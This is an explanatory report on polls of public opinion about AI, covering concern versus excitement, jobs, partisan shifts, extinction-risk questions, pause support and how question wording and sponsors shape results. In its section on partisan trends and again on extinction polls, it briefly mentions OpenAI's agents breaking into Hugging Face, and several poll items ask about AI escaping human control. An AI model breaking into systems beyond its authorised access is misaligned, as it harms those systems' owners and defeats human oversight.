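Some critics accept the label. Technology journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote *Blood in the Machine* (2023), a history of the Luddites, calls himself one. He told NPR that real Luddites are against "technology being used to exploit people" and ask how a machine will affect the way people live and work, not just whether it will make somebody money. Gavin Mueller, who teaches digital media at the University of Amsterdam, declared in the subtitle of his 2021 book that the Luddites "are right about why you hate your job". He sees a larger question behind scepticism about AI: "What kind of future do we want to have?"

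Other people who call themselves Luddites are more worried about their phones. The Luddite Club began among young New Yorkers, and similar clubs have spread to college campuses, where students who grew up with smartphones now avoid them. Many members worry about social media's effects on mental health. In the summer of 2026, anonymous activists in New York organised the "Summer of Ludd", a series of events without social media. Unlike the framework knitters, who wanted to change what their employers did, students who give up smartphones are making a choice about their own lives.

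Nichols wants critics of AI to embrace the name, but not to smash machines, a tactic he thinks has little relevance today. He argues that the Luddites correctly foresaw what factories would do to them, so workers who now distrust AI have a respectable precedent. He is using the accusers' own analogy to defend the critics, and it needs the same scrutiny here. The weavers' losses show that new machines can ruin a skilled trade, but not that AI will ruin any particular one, let alone that it will escape human control.

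Sanders instead rejected the label, saying, "I am not a Luddite." Nichols, who has written a book with him, found the denial understandable but replied that there was "no shame" in the name. A senator who needs votes for a bill has more reason to reject the label than a journalist does, because many of the people he must persuade still hear it as an insult. Sanders is a Luddite by ITIF's definition, since he openly wants to hold back the introduction of a new technology. But the same definition would cover a regulator who delays an unsafe drug, so Sanders could accept the label without conceding that he is wrong about AI.

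## Do people expect more harm or more benefit from AI?

More Americans expect AI to do harm than good, although between a third and a half expect equal amounts of each. Americans' concern jumped between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. In the three years since, the average has barely moved, but young adults have become much more worried and people in their fifties and early sixties less so. People in most other countries polled are less worried than Americans.

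### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for each year.

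| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, aged 18–29 | More concerned, aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

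Almost all of the rise came in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT had been out for two weeks. Those months also brought GPT-4 and the open letters about pausing AI development and about the risk of extinction, so we cannot tell from the timing whether people were reacting to the chatbots or to the news about them. A change in the question's wording does not explain the rise. The 2021 version began with a short explanation of AI that later versions dropped (Pew Research Center, 2026), but the first survey without it gave nearly the same result.

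The latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points, so the rise from 50% to 52% in the last year may be chance. The changes within age groups are much larger. Concern among adults under 30 dipped in 2024, then climbed 16 points in two years. McClain and Park's headline is about these young adults, but concern among people aged 50 to 64 has fallen almost as much since 2023, and the two changes nearly cancel out in the average. The people in each age group also change from year to year. Someone who was 27 in 2021 had left the youngest group by 2026, and people then still at school had joined it.

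A person who thinks AI will probably be useful may still be more concerned than excited because of a small chance of something terrible, so questions about concern don't directly measure what people expect. Pew does ask what people expect to happen to jobs, and the answers have become gloomier. In 2024, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, rising to 71% by June 2026. Only 5% expected more jobs in both years.

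### Why one poll finds 39% and another 55%

Several pollsters asked Americans directly about AI's harms and benefits in 2026, and their headline figures differ widely. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a yearly study with Bentley University, found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the figure at 55%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 42% expected a negative impact on the country, close to the 40% in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) who expected one on society. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a fifth survey for AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. That survey asked, among other things, whether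 AI was developing too fast.

| Survey | Dates and sample | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | Impact on society over 20 years | 40% negative, 16% positive, 31% equally both, 13% not sure |
| Annenberg | 17 February–20 March, 1,330 citizens | Impact on the United States over 10 years | 42% negative, 17% positive, 32% equally both |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | More good than harm, or more harm than good, in "your day-to-day life" | 55% more harm, 34% more good, 11% no opinion |
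| Bentley-Gallup | 2026, American adults | Whether AI does more harm, more good or equal amounts | 39% more harm, 9% more good, 52% equal |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development in the United States | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

Most of the gap between the Gallup and Quinnipiac results comes from the different answer options. More than half of Gallup's respondents chose "equal amounts", which Quinnipiac did not offer. Quinnipiac also asked about AI's effects on people's own lives, while Gallup asked about its effects in general.

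The polls agree far more closely than their headlines suggest when people who didn't take a side are excluded. Pew's February survey also asked how AI would affect people personally, and 31% expected a negative effect, 23% expected a positive one, and the rest expected both equally or were unsure. Among those who took a side, 57% were negative, compared with 62% in Quinnipiac's poll. For AI's effect on society or the country as a whole, the same calculation gives 71% for both Pew and Annenberg.

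This calculation ignores the people in the middle, who may lean one way if a pollster presses them. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that offered only "good" or "bad". In that poll, 57% chose bad for society and 42% chose good. This split is more even than the one among Pew respondents who took a side, so many of the people in the middle seem to lean towards good.

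The trend also depends on the question. Gallup's figure for "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and then went back up. Quinnipiac's rose from 44% to 55% in the year to March 2026, while Pew's measure of concern hardly moved. These results are compatible, because someone who was already more concerned than excited can come to expect more harm without changing their answer to Pew.

Gallup found that since 2023, Americans have become less likely to say that AI does worse than people at driving, financial advice and medical advice. Yet they have come to think worse of its effects, a combination that makes sense if they fear that it will replace workers.

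### Other people's jobs and one's own

People are gloomier about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. In Pew's February survey, negative answers outnumbered positive ones by 24 points for society and by 8 points for the respondents themselves. The difference is greater on jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier.

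Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics quoted by the Quinnipiac University Poll, says people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out. Some may be too confident about their own jobs, but both expectations can be correct. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs, but nine in ten workers would still have theirs.

Asking young adults about their current jobs can miss what worries them about AI. In Quinnipiac's youngest group, people born from 1997 to 2008, 81% expected fewer job opportunities, the highest share of any generation. Yet only 26% of those with a job were concerned that AI would make it obsolete. A student who works in a café, for example, may not fear for that job but may worry a lot about the office job she hopes to get.

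Question wording matters here too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Because it includes reduced hours, this question covers more kinds of loss than Quinnipiac's.

### Hope for medicine, doubts about almost everything else

Medical research is the clearest exception to the pessimism. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries, compared with 22% for the creative arts, 19% for the economy and 14% for household utility costs.

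People are less sure about AI in their own medical care. When Quinnipiac asked about health care, 45% expected more harm and 43% more good. A new drug can help patients who never deal with an AI system, whereas health care brings to mind diagnoses, insurance decisions and conversations with a doctor. Quinnipiac also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both a human and the AI to read the scan, and 3% wanted the AI alone. One of the university's computer scientists took this as a lack of trust in AI. The preference may also be common sense, since a person and a program could catch different mistakes.

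In the arts, people's own experience with AI looks better than their forecast. A person can find a chatbot useful for drafting a song and still expect AI to be bad for musicians. In Pew's February survey, 21% of adults said chatbots helped their creativity and 11% said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults do not use chatbots, so the shares among users are roughly 43% and 22%. Young adults are more divided. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% of adults under 30 say chatbots help their creativity and 20% say chatbots hurt it.

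Quinnipiac found that 65% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. The pollster read out only those three reasons, so the poll cannot show how many opponents also object to AI itself.

### Why are AI experts more hopeful?

People who work on AI are far more optimistic about it than the public. In surveys from the second half of 2024, Pew found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Experts were also less likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (39%, compared with 64% of the public). Stanford University's 2026 AI Index again noted that the public and experts were diverging, according to The Independent's *Anxiety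 about implications of AI is rapidly in the US* (2026).

Pew found its experts by listing authors and speakers from 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 and inviting those who lived in the United States. Just over 1,000 replied. There is no complete list of AI experts from which to draw a probability sample, so the results describe only the people who answered. The method also favours researchers who publish and would miss an economist or a union official who had studied AI's effects for years without attending a technical conference.

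Experts may be more hopeful because they know more, but Quinnipiac's poll gives this only weak support. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 54% expected more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 61% of those who said they knew hardly anything. That difference is small compared with the gap Pew found. However, people who rate their own knowledge highly are not necessarily experts, so real expertise could still make people more hopeful.

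*Self-interest* is another possible reason, since many experts earn their living from AI. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Employment may have shaped their opinions, or people who distrusted the companies may have chosen not to work for them.

The second possibility, a form of *selection*, could explain much of the wider gap. Someone who thinks AI will make the world worse is less likely to spend a career building it. Selection by sex may also contribute, because most AI researchers are men, and men were more optimistic than women in both surveys. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive impact on the country. In the Quinnipiac poll, 42% of men and 26% of women expected more good than harm in their own lives.

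Experts and the public may also disagree because they have different stakes in AI. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 52% of those with household incomes above $200,000 expected more good than harm, compared with 26% of those with incomes below $50,000. An AI researcher with scarce skills might expect to gain and a call-centre worker to lose, and both could be right. But Pew asked about the whole country, so different stakes explain the disagreement only if people judge the country's future partly by their own.

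Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons contributes to the gap, so for now it is poor evidence that the public has misunderstood AI. Expertise in training models is a good reason to trust someone's account of what models can do, but how society shares the gains also depends on wages, taxes and law.

### How the parties changed places

In 2021, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Tech Brew, 2025). The gap has since closed. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. The Republican share fell 9 points after 2023, to 50%.

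In 2026 Democrats became the more worried party on several other measures. Quinnipiac found in March that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called its risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In a survey about companies' reputations, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

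One likely reason is the change of president. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. People seem to have answered partly according to who ran the government. But the change of president cannot explain why Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Biden was president.

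The parties may have moved further apart in the autumn. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. The break-in at Hugging Face, Amodei's call for a slower pace and Trump's posts calling the danger a hoax all came between the two polls, so Republicans may have followed Trump. But some of the difference may come from the method, because YouGov surveys volunteers from an online panel while AP-NORC uses a probability sample.

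Those events had little visible effect on how adults overall answered this question. Pew found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as the 64% AP-NORC found in September. AP-NORC's total may have stayed steady because Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions, much as the age groups did in Pew's series.

Democrats and Republicans still agree about much of what the government should do. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a highly important priority, with similar shares in both parties. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. So did 43% of the people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, so wanting regulation does not necessarily mean being hostile to the technology. According to Labow's account of the AP-NORC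 poll, 39% of Americans said neither party could do the job well.

### Do people fear AI because they don't know it?

Young Americans have become more concerned about AI as more of them use it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity caused the concern. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of adults under 30 who use chatbots rose from 55% in 2024 to 66% in 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly. Over the same two years, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% to 55%. By comparison, only 23% of people aged 65 and over use chatbots.

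Young adults are also the most likely to expect AI to harm society, at 48%, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. The gap is partly because older people are more often unsure. Among those who expected either harm or benefit, 77% of the youngest group and 70% of the oldest expected harm. On Pew's other question, the oldest group is still slightly more likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, at 59% in June.

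Chapman University's yearly survey of Americans' fears appears to support the unfamiliarity theory. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. The Greek news site Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that 46% of people who use AI at least once a week were afraid or very afraid that it will harm the political process, compared with 55% of those who never use it. Chapman surveyed 1,221 adults online from 7 to 21 April 2026.

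That nine-point difference is uncertain because the survey's margin of error, 3.79 points for the whole sample, is much wider for a difference between two smaller groups. If each group had 400 people, it would be about nine points. The survey's ranking is also uncertain. AI's harm to politics came third and its harm to the economy seventh, but according to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*, the margin of error is too large to establish the order from third to tenth place. The magazine also notes that Chapman first asked about AI in 2026. These fears therefore had no earlier rank, and the Marketplace presenter's description of AI as "climbing the ranks" is misleading.

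Even if AI users really are less worried than non-users, worry can still rise among young people who use AI heavily. Suppose that half of young adults use AI in one year, and that 35% of users and 45% of non-users are worried, or 40% overall. Two years later, two-thirds use it, and 50% of users and 62% of non-users are worried, or 54% overall. Users are less worried than non-users in both years, but worry has risen along with use because something else, such as bad news about jobs, has alarmed both groups.

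Fear of AI may also keep people from using it, which would help explain why users are calmer. A one-time survey cannot show whether using AI reduces fear. To test that, a researcher could give some randomly chosen non-users a reason to start and later compare them with the rest.

People who are very concerned about AI may still expect it to do more good than harm. In the Quinnipiac poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were "very concerned", compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. But the first group was also more likely to expect more good than harm in daily life, by 40% to 22%. A programmer who relies on AI every day might give both answers because she finds it useful now but worries about where it will lead.

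Polls differ on which age group is more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. CBS News (2026) reported in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect this, and suggested that familiarity with AI might be the reason. Quinnipiac had found the opposite in March, and so did Pew in June, when 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 63% of those aged 65 and over. The familiarity explanation fits only the CBS result.

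### Americans are unusually worried

In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both. A median of 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, compared with 16% in South Korea, the lowest share. In 15 of the 25 countries, the most common answer was equal concern and excitement.

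Across these countries, Poushter and colleagues found that older people and those who use the internet less were more likely to be mainly concerned. This fits the unfamiliarity theory better than the recent American results do. But people in Italy and the United States are hardly less familiar with computers than people in most of the countries ranked below them, so familiarity does not explain the differences between countries.

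Surveys by the polling company Ipsos show an even wider gap between Asia and the West. In Ipsos's 32-country survey from spring 2024, 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Only 39% agreed in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. The question is about products rather than society, so respondents probably find it easier to answer favourably.

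Ipsos conducts these surveys online, and it warns that in several countries, including Indonesia and Thailand, its respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. The effect could be large. Suppose a third of a country's people live in cities and are well educated, and 80% of them see more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 50% of everyone else. The national figure would be 60%, but if Ipsos reached only the first group, it would report 80%. Weighting the answers by age and sex would not correct this, because the missing people differ in education and where they live.

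This kind of bias cannot explain the whole contrast. Pew surveyed a probability sample of South Koreans by telephone and still found them far less worried than Americans. The Ipsos figures are therefore good evidence that opinion in parts of Asia is more favourable, but weak evidence that four in five Indonesians see more benefits than drawbacks.

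## How many people fear that AI could end humanity, and why do polls disagree?

About a third of Americans say there is a high risk that AI will lead to human extinction. A majority think it could threaten humanity, but very few consider it the most likely cause of extinction. Published results range from 4% to about 75%, mostly because pollsters asked different questions.

The lowest figure comes from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that asked 2,444 American adults online in April 2023 to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. The highest comes from a poll three months later for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution about AI. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), three in four Democrats and Republicans believed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. The one-third figure is from an October 2026 poll by ABC News,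 the Washington Post and Ipsos, which The Pulse of NH reported.

Other pollsters asked about concern, risk or loss of control. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were that AI would end the human race, and in early 2026 it asked the same question about "a technology". Politico's September 2026 poll, described in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), let respondents choose among several levels of risk. Later that month the Quinnipiac University Poll asked about threats to human survival. In early October Reuters and Ipsos asked voters whether AI could get out of control, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

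| Poll | Date | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | The single most likely cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 2026 | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |
| Politico | September 2026 | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 37% almost certain or significant, 63% including moderate |
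| YouGov | February–March 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | April 2023 | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Reuters and Ipsos | October 2026 | Whether AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% of voters said yes |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
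| AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | Whether AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | About 75% said yes |

### Possible, likely or most likely

The same people could produce the 4%, the 33% and the 75% without changing their minds. Imagine 100 people who all put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 20%. Of these, 25 think AI could never wipe us out, 42 think there is a 1% chance it will, 29 say 10%, and 4 say 50%. If a pollster asks whether AI could end humanity, 75 say yes. If the pollster asks whether the risk is high, and they all count 10% or more as high, 33 say yes. But if they have to pick the most likely cause of extinction, only 4 pick AI, because the rest consider nuclear war more likely.

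These probabilities are invented, and pollsters rarely find out what respondents mean by "high" or "moderate". A 10% chance of rain is low, but many people would call a 10% chance of extinction very high.

In the Rethink Priorities poll, where people could pick only one threat, 42% picked nuclear war, and climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic also came ahead of AI. If someone fears AI a great deal but fears nuclear war slightly more, their answer doesn't record their fear of AI. Letting people choose more than one threat reduces this problem, but when YouGov (2025) allowed up to three, nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%) still ranked above AI.

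A time limit also lowers the figures. Rethink Priorities found that 9% of respondents thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. It compares these results with a YouGov poll from the same period that set no time limit, in which 44% called extinction very or somewhat likely. The polls also offered different answer options, so the time limit may not explain the whole gap.

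### What does "concerned" mean?

Rethink Priorities points out that when people are asked how concerned they are about an event, they may answer according to how likely they think it is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. To measure anxiety separately, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in daily life about any negative effects of AI, and 72% said only a little or not at all.

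The cause a pollster names can also change the answer. Fewer people may say they are concerned that some technology will end the human race than say so about AI, even though AI is a technology. In a 2023 survey, YouGov first asked about the end of the human race from any cause, and 43% were concerned. Concern was higher for several specific causes, including AI. YouGov calls this an example of the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a detailed event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Another explanation is that people asked about extinction in general don't think of AI until the pollster mentions it. Either way, the 41% from 2026 is not an upper limit on concern about AI.

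Headlines can present a belief about risk as an emotion. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which 17% chose "almost certain", 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups form a majority only if the people who chose "moderate" are included, and people can see a moderate risk without being terrified. In a YouGov (2026) poll that spring, people could choose any number of words for their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". More people may have become scared after the warnings in September, but Politico's question did not measure that.

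News reports even disagree about what the 17% believe. Blaze Media writes that they believe AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", whereas Landymore attributes a weaker belief to them, that it almost certainly could.

### Has the fear grown?

Polls can show a trend only if they repeat the same question with similar samples, which these did not. The 33% from October 2026 is about eight times the 4% from April 2023 but less than half the 75% from July 2023, so whether fear appears to have risen or fallen depends on which earlier poll is used.

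YouGov has repeatedly asked people how concerned they are that AI could end the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs), then rose again during 2025 (YouGov). Concern fell through 2024 while AI models were improving quickly, which is hard to explain if people were reacting only to what AI could do. News coverage may have raised the April 2023 figure, since that survey came within two weeks of the open letter calling for a pause.

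In Reuters/Ipsos polling, 62% of voters said in October 2026 that AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and AI researchers publicly warned of extinction. These events seem to have persuaded few additional voters that a catastrophe was possible. They may still have made people who already thought so consider it more likely, but that change would not show up in answers to a question about whether it could happen.

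### Extinction ranks below hacking and job loss

The ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll is the best of these for comparing fears, because it covered several dangers on the same scale and used a probability sample of 2,545 adults.

| Danger from the growth of AI | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
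| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction ranks last, but a third of the public saw a high risk of it, which is a large share for such an extreme outcome. About as many people, 34%, saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier. Democrats (40%) were more likely than Republicans (24%) to see a high risk of extinction. The ranking shows which dangers people consider most likely. Someone who rates hacking as the higher risk could still think it more important for the government to prevent extinction.

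People also worry more about human misuse of AI than about AI acting alone. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous agents doing so. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found that most Americans still worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Fear of losing control of AI includes much more than fear of extinction. In August 2025, 67% of Americans agreed that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Someone could agree because they worry about fake videos or a stock market crash, without thinking that a superintelligence might kill anyone.

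### Slow down, pause or stop?

Most Americans want slower AI development, but support for stopping it depends on the alternatives a pollster offers. Politico found that 48% favoured a pause, 31% favoured continuing and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some who chose a pause in Politico's poll would probably have preferred a slowdown. The CBS poll also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

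Pollsters can also affect support by describing who is in favour. In 2023, YouGov tested three versions of a question about pausing some kinds of AI development and found support of 58% to 61%. In one version, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had signed, added the view of leaders who disagreed, and found 51% support. It suggests its more neutral wording lowered support. But YouGov still found 60% support with a version that included an opposing statement, so differences between the samples may explain part of the gap.

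The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised that letter, later asked Americans about AI at the level of human experts and beyond. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. The shares total far more than 100%, so many people must have supported both, which makes sense if they wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards.

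These results are weaker evidence of support for banning superintelligence. People can support a pause until companies prove their systems safe whether they expect that proof within a year or never, and those who expect it within a year would probably oppose a permanent ban. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026) likewise found that voters wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control. Support for these conditions does not show that most voters would accept the bill Sanders proposed in September 2026 to ban the development of superintelligence.

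### What would people give up for safety?

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. For them, a slowdown is a benefit, so the question does not measure what they would give up for it.

Losing ground to China is a more plausible downside, and three polls that mention international competition give very different results. Fox News's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% put safe and responsible development first and 23% put staying ahead of the rest of the world first.

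The margin was much smaller when the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters which approach to AI regulation was riskier. Forty-three percent were more worried about letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, while 33% were more worried about strict regulation that might allow a country like China to lead. The other 23% were not sure. Among those who took a side, 57% considered limited regulation the greater risk, so the "not sure" option explains only part of the difference from the Fox poll. Napolitan also asked about strict government regulation and named a possible downside, which makes it harder to favour than being "careful".

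Polling on data centres shows a similar preference for conditions over a halt. Navigator Research presented the argument that building more data centres would create jobs and help America compete with China, then tested two replies. The reply that companies should build them while protecting consumers and the environment had a net lead of 44 points, compared with 4 for the reply that Americans should slow or stop construction.

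### Who paid for the poll?

A poll's sponsor can influence the result just by choosing the question. For example, polls conflict on whether the federal government should prevent states from making their own AI laws.

*Fabrizio Poll* (Reyner, 2025) reported that 53% of 1,000 voters surveyed for the group Building America's Future preferred one national AI standard, while 33% preferred to let each state set its own. A survey for TechNet, a technology industry group, also found a preference for national rules. The AI Policy Institute, by contrast, found that overriding state AI laws was the least popular proposal it tested. When YouGov asked in spring 2026 about the federal government "blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI", 31% were in support, 40% were opposed and 30% were not sure.

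A voter could favour a national standard and still oppose blocking state laws. "One national standard" suggests that some federal protection will exist, whereas "blocking states" suggests taking protection away. Neither wording indicates whether the national standard would be weak or strong. Building America's Future also claimed that candidates would gain from supporting a national standard "to protect children and empower parents", but its poll cannot separate support for the standard from support for protecting children.

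Groups that want restrictions use suggestive wording too. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, and gave biological and nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. Sixty-three percent said yes, 17% said no, and 20% were unsure. The question mentions only dangers, and "could" makes it hard to say no, so the result is poor evidence of how many people were already worried about AI weapons.

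### How firm are these opinions?

Many people have no settled view of AI policy. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing development would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and the rest, almost a third, were unsure or did not answer. If a poll has no "not sure" option, some of these people will pick an answer on the spot, which makes public opinion look firmer than it is.

*Agreement bias*, the tendency to accept whatever statement a pollster reads out, can inflate support for either side of an issue. A University of Maryland survey in summer 2025 presented arguments for and against regulating AI. According to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025), 77% to 84% of respondents accepted the arguments for acting early against harm, while 59% to 69% accepted those against restricting innovation. At least 36% therefore accepted an argument from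 each side (77 + 59 − 100).

People can consistently believe both that regulation prevents harm and that it slows useful work. Similarly, in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. A poll that presented only one side could have reported a majority for whichever side it chose.

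Answers about superintelligence conflict more clearly. In October 2025, 61% of Americans told YouGov it was likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central. Four months later, 65% told YouGov that a technology had already become more intelligent than people or was likely to do so eventually. Agreement bias could produce both majorities, and so could undecided people, who might answer "somewhat likely" to each statement. A writer could claim that the public expects superintelligence, or that it doesn't, by citing only one of these results.

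Even a sincere fear of extinction may have little effect on how someone votes. Rethink Priorities found that people's daily worry about AI depended more on whether they expected general harm than on whether they expected extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, who mentions *The Terminator* but says he worries most about automation taking jobs, including his own. He also says he can't control how AI develops.

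Reyner's report that a position on AI gives candidates a decisive advantage is weak evidence that AI matters to voters. A pollster who describes a candidate's position on AI makes voters think about AI, but in a real election they also weigh prices, health care and party loyalty. A better test would be to have voters name the issues that matter most to them before mentioning AI. Even voters who put AI first may not know whom to support. In the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 26% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither.

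## When does the public expect human-level AI?

Public expectations vary widely across surveys. In 2018 the typical American thought human-level AI was slightly more likely than not to arrive within ten years, but in 2024 seven in ten Swedes said AI would never do every job as well as people. Much of that difference probably comes from how researchers described the technology and which answers they allowed. Experts' predicted dates depend just as much on how the question is asked.

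### Six predictions from Sweden

In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked Swedes whether AI would lead to each of six changes in society, and when. They invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 answered online or on paper between June and October 2024, a response rate of 25.4%. Respondents who said AI would lead to a change then chose how soon, from less than a year to more than 20 years.

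| AI will lead to | Within 10 years | In 11–20 years | In more than 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very significant medical advances | 57% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| A very large rise in unemployment | 28% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| A very large improvement in living standards | 20% | 16% | 4% | 60% |
| A very large deterioration of democracy | 28% | 10% | 1% | 61% |
| Superintelligent machines that people cannot control | 10% | 14% | 11% | 66% |
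| Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as people | 13% | 10% | 5% | 72% |

"Never" is the researchers' label for people who answered that AI "will not lead to" something. The questionnaire had no "don't know" option and no way to state a probability. If every Swede thought there was a 40% chance that machines would one day do all jobs as well as people, they would probably all answer that it will not happen, and the table would show 100% under "never".

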